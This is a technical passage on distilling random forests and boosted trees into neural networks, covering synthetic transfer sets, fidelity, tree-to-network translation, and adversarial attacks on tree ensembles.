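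Fakoor and colleagues train a network to predict the distribution of each feature from all the others. They then replace the features of a real training example one by one with draws from those distributions, which is called Gibbs sampling. MUNGE is a rough version of this method that uses a neighbour's value instead of a learned distribution. One to five rounds of replacement worked best. More rounds produced examples less like the real data, probably because the network had too little data to learn the distributions exactly.

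They compared the methods on 30 datasets, adding up to ten synthetic inputs for every real one. The average accuracies on the 21 classification datasets were:

| Inputs that the teacher labelled | Two classes (12 datasets) | More classes (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| None, student trained on true labels | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| Original training inputs | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GAN | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| MUNGE | 83.7% | 82.8% |
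| Gibbs sampling, one round | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| *The teacher itself* | 84.4% | 83.8% |

With two classes, MUNGE did no better than the original inputs, and its advantage over training without a teacher was not statistically significant. With more classes, it was clearly useful. The GAN performed worse than MUNGE in both columns, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse with a different GAN, so neither method is reliably better. The table gives little evidence about neural students in particular, because the teachers combined trees and nearest neighbours with neural networks, and each student was whichever of four model types, three of them tree-based, did best on validation data. However, Fakoor and colleagues report that MUNGE greatly improved the neural students and helped the tree-based ones less.

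### Sampling from the split points

All of these methods treat the teacher as a black box. But anyone with access to a forest can read its thresholds, which are the exact places where its output can change. Cohen, Foley and colleagues (2018) use these thresholds to generate synthetic inputs in *Universal Approximation Functions for Fast Learning to Rank*. For each feature, they list all of its thresholds in the forest, along with its minimum and maximum in the training data. They sort the list and replace each adjacent pair of values with its midpoint. To create a synthetic input, they pick one midpoint at random for each feature.

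If a feature runs from 0 to 10 and the trees split it at 3 and 4, the sorted list is 0, 3, 4, 10 and the midpoints are 1.5, 3.5 and 7. All values in the same interval fall on the same side of every split, so one midpoint can stand for all of them. A third of the synthetic inputs have the value 3.5, whereas uniform sampling would choose a value between 3 and 4 only 10% of the time. The method therefore samples most densely where the forest's split points are closest together.

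With many features, there are still too many combinations of midpoints to label them all. Ten thresholds on each of ten features give 11 midpoints per feature and $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, combinations. The method also chooses each feature's value independently, so it produces many inputs that are as unrealistic as those from separate sampling. Cohen and colleagues make half of each training batch of 5,000 synthetic and half real, which keeps the student close to the data. The method needs trees, because support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no thresholds.

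### Results in web search

Cohen and colleagues developed the method for learning to rank, in which a model scores each document for a search query and the search engine sorts by score. The target is a single number, so the student minimises the squared difference between its score and the teacher's, without using a temperature. One teacher was a boosted ensemble trained on MSN30K, a public dataset that describes each document by 136 features and pairs each of its 30,000-odd queries with roughly 120 documents. The other was a random forest for GOV2, a collection of web pages.

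They measured quality by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top. On MSN30K the forest scored 0.6004 and a four-layer student 0.5950. On GOV2 both scored 0.2995. The difference was not significant on either dataset, while the same network trained directly on human relevance judgements did significantly worse, at 0.5639 and 0.2531. The students' targets came from the forest, and half their inputs came from its split points. There was no run that used real inputs alone, so how much the split points contributed is unknown.

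Cohen and colleagues also reported that, for larger forests, their student networks ran 2 to 10 times faster than QuickScorer, a fast program for running tree ensembles. *Distilled Neural Networks for Efficient Learning to Rank* (2022) disputes that comparison because the QuickScorer timings came from an earlier publication that used a single thread on a different processor, while the networks ran on several threads. When the 2022 paper tested both models in C++ on one thread of the same processor, a forest of 878 trees took 8.2 microseconds per document and the four-layer student took 24.4. The forest also ranked better.

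The researchers then made two changes. They distilled from a more accurate ensemble with 256 leaves per tree, which was too slow for live use but cost the student nothing at run time. They also pruned a smaller network, setting 98.7% of the weights in its first layer to zero and retraining the rest. About 700 of that layer's 54,400 weights survived. The results on MSN30K, using NDCG@10, a measure of how well the first ten results are ordered on which 1 is perfect, were:

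| Model | NDCG@10 | Microseconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, 300 trees with 64 leaves | 0.5230 | 3.0 |
| Forest, 878 trees with 64 leaves | 0.5246 | 8.2 |
| Student before pruning | 0.5222 | 3.8 |
| Student after pruning | 0.5246 | 2.6 |
| *Teacher, 600 trees with 256 leaves* | 0.5291 | not timed |

The pruned student matched the larger of the two fast forests in about a third of the time, though it ranked less accurately than its own teacher. On a second dataset, Istella-S, with 33,018 queries and 220 features, the students were competitive at most speeds, but the forests had a slight advantage where ranking quality was highest.

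## How the labels shape the student's decision boundary

With two classes, a student network computes one log-odds score $s$ for each input and converts it to a probability $q=1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the teacher gives the same input a probability $p$, the cross-entropy penalty and its derivative are

$$\ell(s)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q) \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ell}{ds}=q-p$$

Training lowers the student's score wherever its probability is above the teacher's and raises it wherever it is below, until the two are equal. With enough capacity and enough labelled inputs, the student matches the teacher's probability in the regions the transfer set covers, so its decision boundary there lies where the teacher's probability crosses one half. This training doesn't use the true labels, so if a forest is wrong about some region, the student learns the same wrong class there.

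Some common variants of the loss lead to the same boundary. A higher temperature moves probabilities towards one half but leaves a probability of exactly one half unchanged. Squared error between the two probabilities has the derivative $2(q-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is also zero when they match, although the factor $q(1-q)$ makes corrections very slow when the student is confidently wrong.

Adding the true labels to the loss moves the student's decision boundary. If the teacher's term has weight $\alpha$, the teacher gives the positive class probability $p$ at some point, and a share $\eta$ of the real examples around that point are positive, the student's combined target there averages $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)\eta$ at $T=1$. Suppose $\alpha=0.7$, the forest gives the positive class 0.55, and only 30% of the examples are positive. The target is 0.475, so the student disagrees with the forest and chooses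 the negative class, which is more accurate at that point because 70% of the examples are negative.

### Five trees and six labels

Real students have limited capacity and see a limited number of inputs, and a small example shows how the labels affect them. The example has one feature that runs from 0 to 1 and a forest of five trees, each with one split, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each tree votes for the positive class when the input is above its split. The majority vote changes at 0.5, which is the forest's decision boundary.

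The student is a logistic curve, the simplest possible network, with a slope $a$ and a boundary $b$:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}$$

The transfer set has six inputs. The last column gives the probabilities of the student that best fits the soft labels.

| Input | Soft label | Hard label | Student trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 |
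| 0.55 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.97 |

With hard labels, any boundary between 0.45 and 0.55 classifies all six inputs correctly, and a steeper curve always has a lower loss. If the boundary is at 0.5, a slope of 50 gives the input 0.55 a probability of 0.92, and a slope of 100 gives it 0.99. The slope keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits it, while the boundary moves to the midpoint, 0.5. The student ends up assigning a probability near 0 or 1 to an input on which the five trees split three to two.

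With soft labels, the best slope is about 8 and the boundary is near 0.51. A slope of 50 would now be too steep, because its output of 0.92 is far above the label of 0.6 and the derivative pushes it back down. So the soft labels preserve how gradually the forest's output changes, but in this example they place the boundary slightly less accurately than the hard labels do.

The soft-label boundary is wrong because a logistic curve is symmetric, but the five splits aren't arranged symmetrically. Moving the last tree's split from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the forest's boundary at 0.5 and the hard labels unchanged, but it raises the soft label at 0.75 from 0.8 to 1. The best-fitting student then has a slope of about 11 and a boundary near 0.48. A rigid student's boundary can therefore depend on trees that split far from it.

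A larger network could fit all six soft labels exactly. Its output would then have to cross one half at some input between 0.45 and 0.55, but the labels don't determine where. Narrowing that range would require labels for inputs closer to the forest's own threshold.

### Jumps that a network cannot copy

More inputs and more capacity still leave one kind of error. A forest's probability jumps at each split, while the output of an ordinary network is continuous. Suppose the teacher's probability jumps from $p_-$ to $p_+$ at some point, a height of $h=|p_+-p_-|$, and the student's output there is $v$. By the triangle inequality,

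$$|v-p_-|+|v-p_+|\;\ge\;h$$

so at least one of the two differences is $h/2$ or more. Since the student's output stays close to $v$ just to either side of the jump, its error must come arbitrarily close to $h/2$, or exceed it, somewhere nearby. No amount of training removes this error.

In a forest of 500 trees, one tree's split changes the average by at most $1/500$, so the student's unavoidable error from that split is at most 0.001. Jumps add up when many trees split at the same value, as they do on a yes-or-no feature. But real inputs never fall between "no" and "yes", so the student's output can rise gradually across that gap without causing an error on any of them. Hard labels turn the forest's output into a single jump of height 1 at the decision boundary, where the student's error must reach at least one half.

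Boosted trees add their outputs to the log-odds, so the size of a jump depends on the leaf values. A tree that changes the log-odds by $\Delta$ at the boundary can change the probability by up to $\tanh(\Delta/4)$. If $\Delta=0.2$, the probability jumps by 0.05 and the error is at least 0.025. If $\Delta=1$, the probability jumps from 0.38 to 0.62 and the error is at least 0.12.

A steep student can confine such errors to a narrow band. To stay within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher everywhere except in a band of width $\delta$, its output has to rise by at least $h-2\varepsilon$ inside the band, where $h$ is the height of the teacher's jump. For the boosted jump from 0.38 to 0.62, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, that requires an average slope of about 14 in probability per unit of the feature. The student distilled from the five trees has a slope of 2 at its boundary.

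A forest with many small steps should be easy to match in probability, but its boundary is easy to misplace. Where the student's probability rises with slope $m$, an error of $\varepsilon$ moves its boundary by roughly $\varepsilon/m$. For example, at the forest's true boundary of 0.5, the five-tree student gives a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.50, and with a slope of 2 that error shifts its boundary by 0.01. With a boosted model that takes large steps, the probabilities near a jump are harder to match, but the labels on either side show clearly where the boundary is. Both predictions are theoretical, and they concern inputs very close to the boundary, where few test examples lie.

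### Measured results with non-neural teachers

Bodensteiner provides the most detailed measurements, from the 19 tasks on which he tested MUNGE. He trained each student to minimise the squared error to its teacher's probabilities, then compared it with the teacher and with a network trained directly on the original data. He tuned both networks by the same procedure over 100 settings.

The students outperformed the directly trained networks by between 1 and 3 percentage points on 12 tasks, and by 34 points on one, the logic puzzle monks-problems-2. Three students made slightly fewer errors than their teachers. The comparison with the directly trained networks doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels, because those networks trained on between about 500 and 45,000 examples and the students trained on many more.

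Bodensteiner also retrained the students on transfer sets of different sizes. The table gives error rates, in per cent, for five of the tasks:

| Task | Teacher | Network without a teacher | Student, 10,000 inputs | Student, 100,000 | Student, 1 million | Teacher's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Boosted trees | 17.2 | 23.7 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 5.4 |
| monks-problems-2 | Boosted trees | 34.3 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
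| Phoneme | Forest | 20.7 | 17.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Support vector machine | 10.7 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Credit | Support vector machine | 27.4 | 27.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 23.5 |

Enlarging the transfer set from 10,000 to 50,000 inputs improved the students on 18 of the 19 tasks, often by five points or more. Beyond 100,000 the gains were small and irregular, and nine students got worse when the set grew from 500,000 to a million. Bodensteiner had tuned the networks for 100,000 inputs and kept those settings throughout, which may have hurt the results for the largest transfer sets.

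Electricity is the clear failure. With 10,000 synthetic inputs, the student did worse than a network trained without a teacher, and with a million it closed less than half of the gap between that network and the boosted trees. On most tasks, the student's squared difference from the teacher was about the same on synthetic inputs as on real test examples. On electricity it was typically larger on the synthetic inputs, so the student had trouble reproducing the teacher's labels even on the kind of input it trained on. This suggests that the cause was something other than too few synthetic inputs in the right places. The boosted model was among the best on its dataset, and its boundary may have been too intricate for the networks tested, which were at most 256 units wide in the first layer.

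He then compared the teacher's and student's probabilities on each test example. The average absolute difference was below 0.05 on 14 tasks, between 0.05 and 0.075 on four, and above 0.15 on electricity. Support vector machines were the easiest to copy, with a correlation between teacher and student above 0.97 on all seven of their tasks. This fits the argument about continuity, because the output of a Platt-scaled support vector machine with a smooth kernel has no jumps. But he used each teacher on a different dataset, so those seven tasks may have been easier anyway.

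Forests and boosted trees were about equally hard to copy. If step size mattered most, the forests should have been easier, but five forests and seven boosted models are too few to test that properly. The tuning options for the students also included an activation function shaped like a blunted step, intended to help them imitate splits. For the forests' students, tuning always selected the ordinary ReLU instead, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones.

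Sung and colleagues covered more tasks in less detail, and just over half of their best students matched or beat their forests. A few bad failures, which the researchers have not yet explained, pulled down the students' average. Their pipelines filled in missing values and rotated the features by principal component analysis before passing the data to the forest. The paper appeared in March 2026, but its references stop at 2018 and its networks are typical of that time, with at most five layers of 400 units. The most versatile network had two such layers. The researchers also trained a forest to predict the best setting from a description of the dataset, but its predictions were not good.

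It is harder to tell what these students learned from their teachers. The forests labelled their own training data, which forests tend to memorise, so the labels each student saw may have been close to the true ones. Sung and colleagues did not train any networks directly on the true labels for comparison, so some of their students may have matched the forest's accuracy just by learning the task. They also reported only accuracy, not how often student and forest chose the same class.

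Reinders and Rosenhahn (2019), in *Neural Random Forest Imitation*, give some evidence that the range of the labels matters. They generated inputs from a forest by picking a class, walking down each tree towards leaves that favour it, and changing any feature value that would have sent the input the other way. When they did this with all the trees, nearly every input got a probability of about 0.8 for the chosen class. When they used a random subset of trees for each input and avoided undoing earlier changes, the probabilities were spread much more evenly. The student's test accuracy rose from 33.6% to 41.2% on one set of image features, and from 78.6% to 84.9% on another. The new procedure changed the inputs as well as their labels, so the labels may not account for all of the gain. But a student trained only on labels near 0.8 learns little about where the forest is unsure, which is where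 the student's boundary has to run.

### Accuracy without fidelity

A student can match its teacher's accuracy while making different predictions. On a liver-disease dataset, Bodensteiner's boosted trees and their student both had an error rate of 28.6%, but the correlation between their probabilities was below 0.90, and the student had a lower log-loss (0.542 against 0.583). Across the 19 tasks, seven students had a lower log-loss than their teachers, whereas a perfect copy would have had the same log-loss as its teacher.

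Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied this difference in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, using only neural teachers. They measured fidelity both as the share of test inputs on which teacher and student rank the same class first and as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities.

Agreement on the top class can be misleading, because accurate models agree with one another regardless of what they learned from. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, while a model with 55% accuracy can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a second student from an independently trained teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. It often agreed with that teacher nearly as much as the teacher's own student did. Neither Bodensteiner nor Sung and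 colleagues ran this kind of control, so even close agreement in their experiments would not prove that a student had copied behavior specific to its forest.

Distillation worked well on handwritten digits, an easy problem. A small network trained on 200 examples was about 85% accurate, and students with the same architecture came to agree with it on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a deeper network and a student with the same architecture agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added. With few synthetic images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding more raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which gave the student more to learn, agreement and accuracy rose together.

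The choice of transfer set explained little of the shortfall. In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained the teacher on half of the data and distilled it on either half. The student distilled on the teacher's own half was more accurate but less faithful and worse calibrated than the one distilled on the unseen half. The best agreement between student and teacher was only around 85%. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, different ways of altering the images raised agreement to no more than 86%.

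They traced the problem mainly to optimisation, since the students failed to match their teachers even on the transfer set. One student reached 79% agreement there after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Yet a perfect solution existed, because the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could have used the same weights. When the researchers started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it still reached a poor solution if the teacher's share was 25% or less. At 37.5%, it reached almost 100% agreement.

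Applying this to forests requires care. A dataset with two classes and a few dozen features may be closer to the digits than to CIFAR-100. Most of Bodensteiner's student networks fit their labels well, though his electricity result looks more like the hard case. A forest's output also has jumps, so there is no guarantee that some setting of an ordinary smooth network's weights reproduces it.

Later work disagrees about how much fidelity helps. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that certain systematic departures from the teacher's probabilities are desirable, and *Why does Knowledge Distillation Work?* (2024) proposes that diversity within an ensemble of teachers improves the student while lowering its fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found instead that, when student and teacher had the same architecture, higher agreement went with a larger benefit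 from distillation on small datasets, though agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the two. These papers all concern whether fidelity improves accuracy. Whether the student has inherited the teacher's weak points is a question about fidelity itself, which high accuracy does not guarantee.

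Poor calibration can be a sign that a student has copied its teacher poorly. Stanton and colleagues found that among students of neural ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also lists this link as established. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, which distils neural teachers for tabular data, tree-based students inherited the teacher's calibration reasonably well, but neural students did not. Neural students distilled from a forest should be checked for the same loss, since it occurs even when the teacher is neural.

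Another sign is disagreement close to the boundary. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes images on which a neural teacher and its student agree until a small change makes them disagree, and others on which they still predict the same class but with very different confidence. The shifted boundary of the five-tree forest's student also causes disagreement about the class. The student agrees with the forest on all six inputs of the transfer set, but moving an input from 0.49 to 0.505 changes the forest's prediction and not the student's.

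Students can also learn from soft labels part of the shape of the teacher's boundary away from the points they are trained on. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher network on points in a plane with random labels from three classes, so that it could only memorise them. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the classes alone classified about 30% of the held-out points correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve, while students trained on the teacher's soft labels classified about 50% correctly.

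The effect depended strongly on temperature. In a second experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 113, and students copied what the teacher had learned more closely at higher temperatures, whether it was good or bad. One teacher had memorised its examples without learning the rule. At a temperature of 10, its students copied its function, including its failures. At 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, its students could discover the rule and outperform it.

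Behrens and Zdeborová used only neural teachers, with students of the same architecture. A forest's soft labels should also carry information about memorised labels, but more locally. A forest averages the labels of training examples that share leaves with the input, so a memorised label also affects the soft labels of its neighbours. A student trained on those soft labels could learn traces of the memorised label without ever seeing its example. With fully grown trees, the label doesn't affect inputs that share no leaf with its example in any tree, whereas changing one weight in a neural teacher can alter its output everywhere.

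### Translating the trees directly

One can avoid the uncertainty of training by writing the forest's splits into the network. The idea goes back to Sethi's "entropy nets" of 1990. Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, set out a version in which a tree with $K$ leaves becomes a network with two hidden layers:

1. The first layer has $K-1$ units, one per split. Each outputs $+1$ if the input is on the right of its split and $-1$ if it is on the left.
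2. The second layer has $K$ units, one per leaf. Each connects only to the splits on the path to its leaf, with weight $+1$ where the path turns right and $-1$ where it turns left. It adds up these signals, subtracts the length of the path and adds one half. The result is positive only if the input took every turn on that path.
3. The output layer returns the value stored in the one leaf whose unit is positive.

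Suppose a tree first tests whether feature 1 is at least 0.5. If not, the input goes to leaf A. If so, the tree tests whether feature 2 is at least 0.3, and the input goes to leaf C if it is and leaf B if it isn't. For an input of (0.7, 0.1), the first layer outputs $+1$ and $-1$. The path to leaf B goes right and then left, so its unit computes $(+1)(+1)+(-1)(-1)-2+\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ and switches on. Leaf C's unit computes $1-1-2+\tfrac12=-1\tfrac12$, leaf A's also gives $-1\tfrac12$, and both stay off. The network has exactly the tree's boundary, including its jumps, and averaging one such network per tree reproduces the forest.

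Exact steps have no useful gradient, so Biau and colleagues make the network trainable by replacing each step with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the sharpness. With $\gamma=100$, a split unit outputs 0.76 at a distance of 0.01 and 0.9999 at 0.05. The $h/2$ bound applies to this network because it is continuous, but its errors lie in thin bands around known splits, whereas an ordinary student can be wrong anywhere. Starting from these weights is also the closest a forest's student can come to starting from its teacher's weights, which was the only change that gave Stanton and colleagues almost perfect agreement between student and teacher. They tested it only with neural teachers, so its benefit for a forest's student is an inference.

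People who translate a forest into a network usually want to improve on it. Biau and colleagues continued training on the true labels and report that their networks outperformed random forests in most situations. In this training, the true label replaces the teacher's probability in the derivative, so the boundary moves away from the forest's wherever that fits the data better.

Translation also produces very large networks, because each split and leaf needs its own unit. For image features from CIFAR-10, Reinders and Rosenhahn needed 27.2 million parameters to translate a forest and 0.1 million for a trained student that matched its accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 694.5 million and 0.3 million. Most weights in the translated networks are zero, so sparse storage would narrow the gap. Reinders and Rosenhahn also compared only accuracy, not how often the student and forest made the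 same predictions, so the student may have had a different boundary from the forest. On some tasks the student was more accurate, which they attribute to it being too small to overfit as the individual trees had.

Other methods keep only part of the trees. *Transferring Tree Ensembles to Neural Networks* (Siu, 2019) presents TreeGrad, which gives each split a probability of sending the input left or right and multiplies these probabilities along the path to each leaf. In an example with a small iris-classification tree, this soft routing gives one input a 91% probability of reaching the correct leaf and an 8% probability of reaching another, while hard routing returns exactly the original tree's output.

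Siu's experiments, however, kept only the structure of the trees from LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, and reset all the weights to random values. With 100 trees, the retrained networks were about as accurate as LightGBM on seven datasets, but they often relied on different features. On a soybean dataset, both were 93.6% accurate, but the rank correlation between their lists of important features was only 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order.

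*Symbolic Branch Networks* (Rodríguez-Salas, 2025) discards the trees' thresholds. Each path through a tree, down to the last split before a leaf, becomes one unit. The unit connects only to the features that the path tests and to the classes of the training examples that follow it. In the main version, training adjusts the strength of the feature connections but cannot add new ones. These networks matched or beat the boosted-tree library XGBoost on most of 28 datasets, though their structure came from an ensemble of highly randomised trees rather than from XGBoost. The networks inherit which features the trees test together but not the thresholds, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same decision boundary as the trees.

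*DeepGBM*, the system by Ke and colleagues for data that arrives continuously, combines translation with distillation. It splits the boosted trees into random groups and trains one network per group. A student that sees only the ensemble's output gets one number per input, but these networks also learn which leaf the input reaches in each tree:

1. For each group, a small layer compresses the list of leaves that an input reaches into a short vector, from which a linear formula can recover the group's total output.
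2. The group's network learns to predict that vector from the input, using only the features that those trees consider important.
3. The linear formula turns the predicted vector into an output, and the outputs of all groups are added.

Inputs in different leaves can thus have different targets even when the trees' total outputs for them are almost the same, so the network learns more about where the splits lie. The distilled part of *DeepGBM* alone had a higher AUC than the boosted trees on all six classification tasks, for example 0.7816 versus 0.7605 for predicting flight delays. It was also trained on the true labels, so its higher AUC doesn't show how closely it matches the trees. When new data arrives, *DeepGBM* drops the leaf targets and trains only on the new labels.

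## How tree ensembles are attacked

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, for example, works out whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the network's loss $L$, then moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

On a tree ensemble, this formula returns the input unchanged because the gradient is zero everywhere inside a box. Estimating the gradient by nudging one feature at a time also fails, unless a nudge crosses a wall of the box.

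The missing gradient stops these attacks, but it doesn't make the ensemble robust. Robustness depends on how far an input is from the nearest box with a different class, and that box can be very close even though the output is constant up to its boundary. An attacker can search for the box directly, or distill the ensemble into a neural network and follow the network's gradient.

### One leaf from every tree

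Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the ensemble's score is the sum of those leaves' values. (For a forest that averages probabilities, a leaf's value is its probability minus one half.) An attacker can therefore search over combinations of leaves instead of over inputs. The boxes of the chosen leaves must overlap, because otherwise no input reaches all of them, and their values must add up to a score on the other side of zero. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, set up the problem this way. For an input $x$ with a positive score, it is

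$$\min_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K}\ \mathrm{dist}\Big(x,\ \bigcap_{t=1}^{K} B(\ell_t)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigcap_{t=1}^{K} B(\ell_t)\neq\varnothing,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{K} v(\ell_t)<0$$

where $\ell_t$ is the leaf chosen in tree $t$, $B(\ell_t)$ is its box, $v(\ell_t)$ is its value and $K$ is the number of trees. The distance is easy to compute because boxes overlap in a smaller box. Each feature keeps its value if that value already lies within the smaller box's range, and otherwise moves to the nearer end of the range.

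Take three trees with one split each, and two features that run from 0 to 10. Tree 1 votes for the positive class when feature 1 is below 5, tree 2 when feature 2 is below 6, and tree 3 when feature 1 is below 8. A positive vote counts as $+1$ and a negative vote as $-1$. The splits produce six boxes, with these scores:

| | Feature 1 below 5 | Feature 1 from 5 to 8 | Feature 1 at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
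| Feature 2 below 6 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 at least 6 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

There are eight ways to pick one leaf per tree but only six boxes, because feature 1 can't be both below 5 for tree 1 and at least 8 for tree 3.

The input (4, 4) has a score of $+3$. Raising either feature 1 to 5 or feature 2 to 6 flips one vote and leaves the score at $+1$. Making both changes brings the score to $-1$ at (5, 6), a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.24$ from the input. The other option is to raise feature 1 to 8, which flips trees 1 and 3 but moves the input a distance of 4. The nearest adversarial example is therefore (5, 6), measured by either straight-line distance or the largest change to any one feature. If the attacker instead minimizes the number of features changed, (8, 4) is better because it changes only one.

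### Exact attacks

Checking every combination of leaves works for three trees, but 300 trees with 256 leaves each have up to $256^{300}$ combinations, a number with more than 700 digits. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even when distance is ignored, deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete. It is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true".

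The proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a small tree that tests the clause's three variables. If the formula has 13 clauses, each tree outputs $-13$ at the leaf where its clause fails and $+1$ at every other leaf. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13, while one that fails a single clause scores $12-13=-1$. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

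This is a worst-case result about specially constructed trees. An attacker on a real classifier usually has examples of both classes already and only needs to find a closer one. Kantchelian and colleagues did this exactly by writing the attack as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which mature commercial solvers exist. Each split gets a variable that is 1 if the input falls below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For the three trees above, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for "feature 1 is below 5", "feature 1 is below 8" and "feature 2 is below 6". The smallest squared distance from (4, 4) is then the solution of

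$$\min\ 20-a-15b-4c\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\le b,\qquad a+b+c\le 1$$

The constraint $a\le b$ rules out the impossible combinations, because a value below 5 is also below 8. The second constraint allows at most one positive vote. The best solution is $b=1$ and $a=c=0$, which is the point (5, 6), at a squared distance of 5. Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, and constraints that switch on exactly one leaf per tree. The program can further restrict the inputs to possible ones, for instance by requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be "yes".

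Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on the 2s and 6s from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained seven kinds of model, including 1,000 boosted trees, a random forest of 80 trees, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a small neural network, and attacked each on the same 100 images. The boosted trees and the forest were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest to fool by every measure of distance. Even linear models with error rates of 1.5% were harder to fool. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest.

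The comparison with the linear models is firm because the solver found the smallest possible change for both them and the trees. The attacks on the neural network and the support vector machine had to be approximate and may have missed smaller changes, so the trees' disadvantage against those two models could be partly an artefact. The attacks also change pixels independently. In a loan application, some features are fixed and others depend on each other, so a small distance between feature values doesn't necessarily mean an easy attack.

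### Faster searches

The exact program can take minutes or even hours for a single input. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a search that starts from any input that the ensemble assigns to the wrong class and moves closer by changing one tree's leaf at a time:

1. Find the point nearest to the original input within the current overlap of boxes.
2. Identify the trees whose walls keep that point from moving closer.
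3. For each of these trees, list the other leaves that still overlap with the boxes of all the remaining trees.
4. Among the resulting combinations that still give the wrong class, move to the one closest to the original input. Stop when none is closer than the current one.

In the three-tree example, suppose the search starts at (9, 9), where all the votes are negative. The nearest point in that box is (8, 6), at a distance of 4.47. Changing tree 3's leaf leads to the box that contains (5, 6), at 2.24, while changing tree 2's leaf leads to (8, 4), at 4. The search moves to (5, 6) and stops there. If it had started at (9, 3), it would have stopped at (8, 4), because no single change of leaf leads from there to a closer point. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by running the search from 20 random starting points. On MNIST, a search took about 159 steps and compared about 368 combinations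 at each step, which took roughly as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

Attacks that need only hard labels were designed for models whose internals the attacker can't see. They start from an input of another class, move towards the original until the label is about to change back, and then move along the boundary, using a hundred or more queries for each step. The boundary of a tree ensemble has many corners where these attacks can get stuck. In the example, an attack that has reached (8, 4) can follow the boundary to (5, 6) only through the corner at (8, 6), which is further from the original input, so it can't reach (5, 6) if it accepts only closer points. The leaf search also gets stuck at (8, 4), but in deeper trees a single leaf can restrict several features, so one change of leaf can jump past such a corner.

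Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on boosted trees, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average size of the largest change to any feature and the time per input. Sign-OPT is one of the hard-label attacks.

| Dataset | Features | Exact program | Leaf search | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.222 (0.01 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.258 (0.3 s) |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.24 s) | 0.195 (3.7 s) |
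| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 784 | 0.013 (15 min) | 0.028 (0.37 s) | 0.155 (4.4 s) |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.047 (0.5 s) |
| HIGGS particle collisions | 28 | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.009 (0.5 s) |

On MNIST, the exact minimum change of 0.014 is less than 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. HopSkipJump, another hard-label attack, found a smaller change than Sign-OPT there, but it was still 0.117. Hard-label attacks alone would therefore make these trees seem about eight times as robust as they were. The ratios are approximate because the exact figures for the four larger datasets are averages over only 50 inputs, compared with 500 for the other methods.

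The leaf search came even closer to the true minimum on random forests. By straight-line distance, its adversarial examples were at most 7% further away than the exact ones on all nine datasets, and on six of them the average distances were identical to three decimal places. Forests weren't consistently easier or harder to fool than boosted trees. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the exact minimum was 0.009 for the forest and 0.014 for the boosted trees on MNIST, but 0.032 for the forest and 0.013 for the boosted trees on Fashion-MNIST. Special training can make both kinds of ensemble harder to attack.

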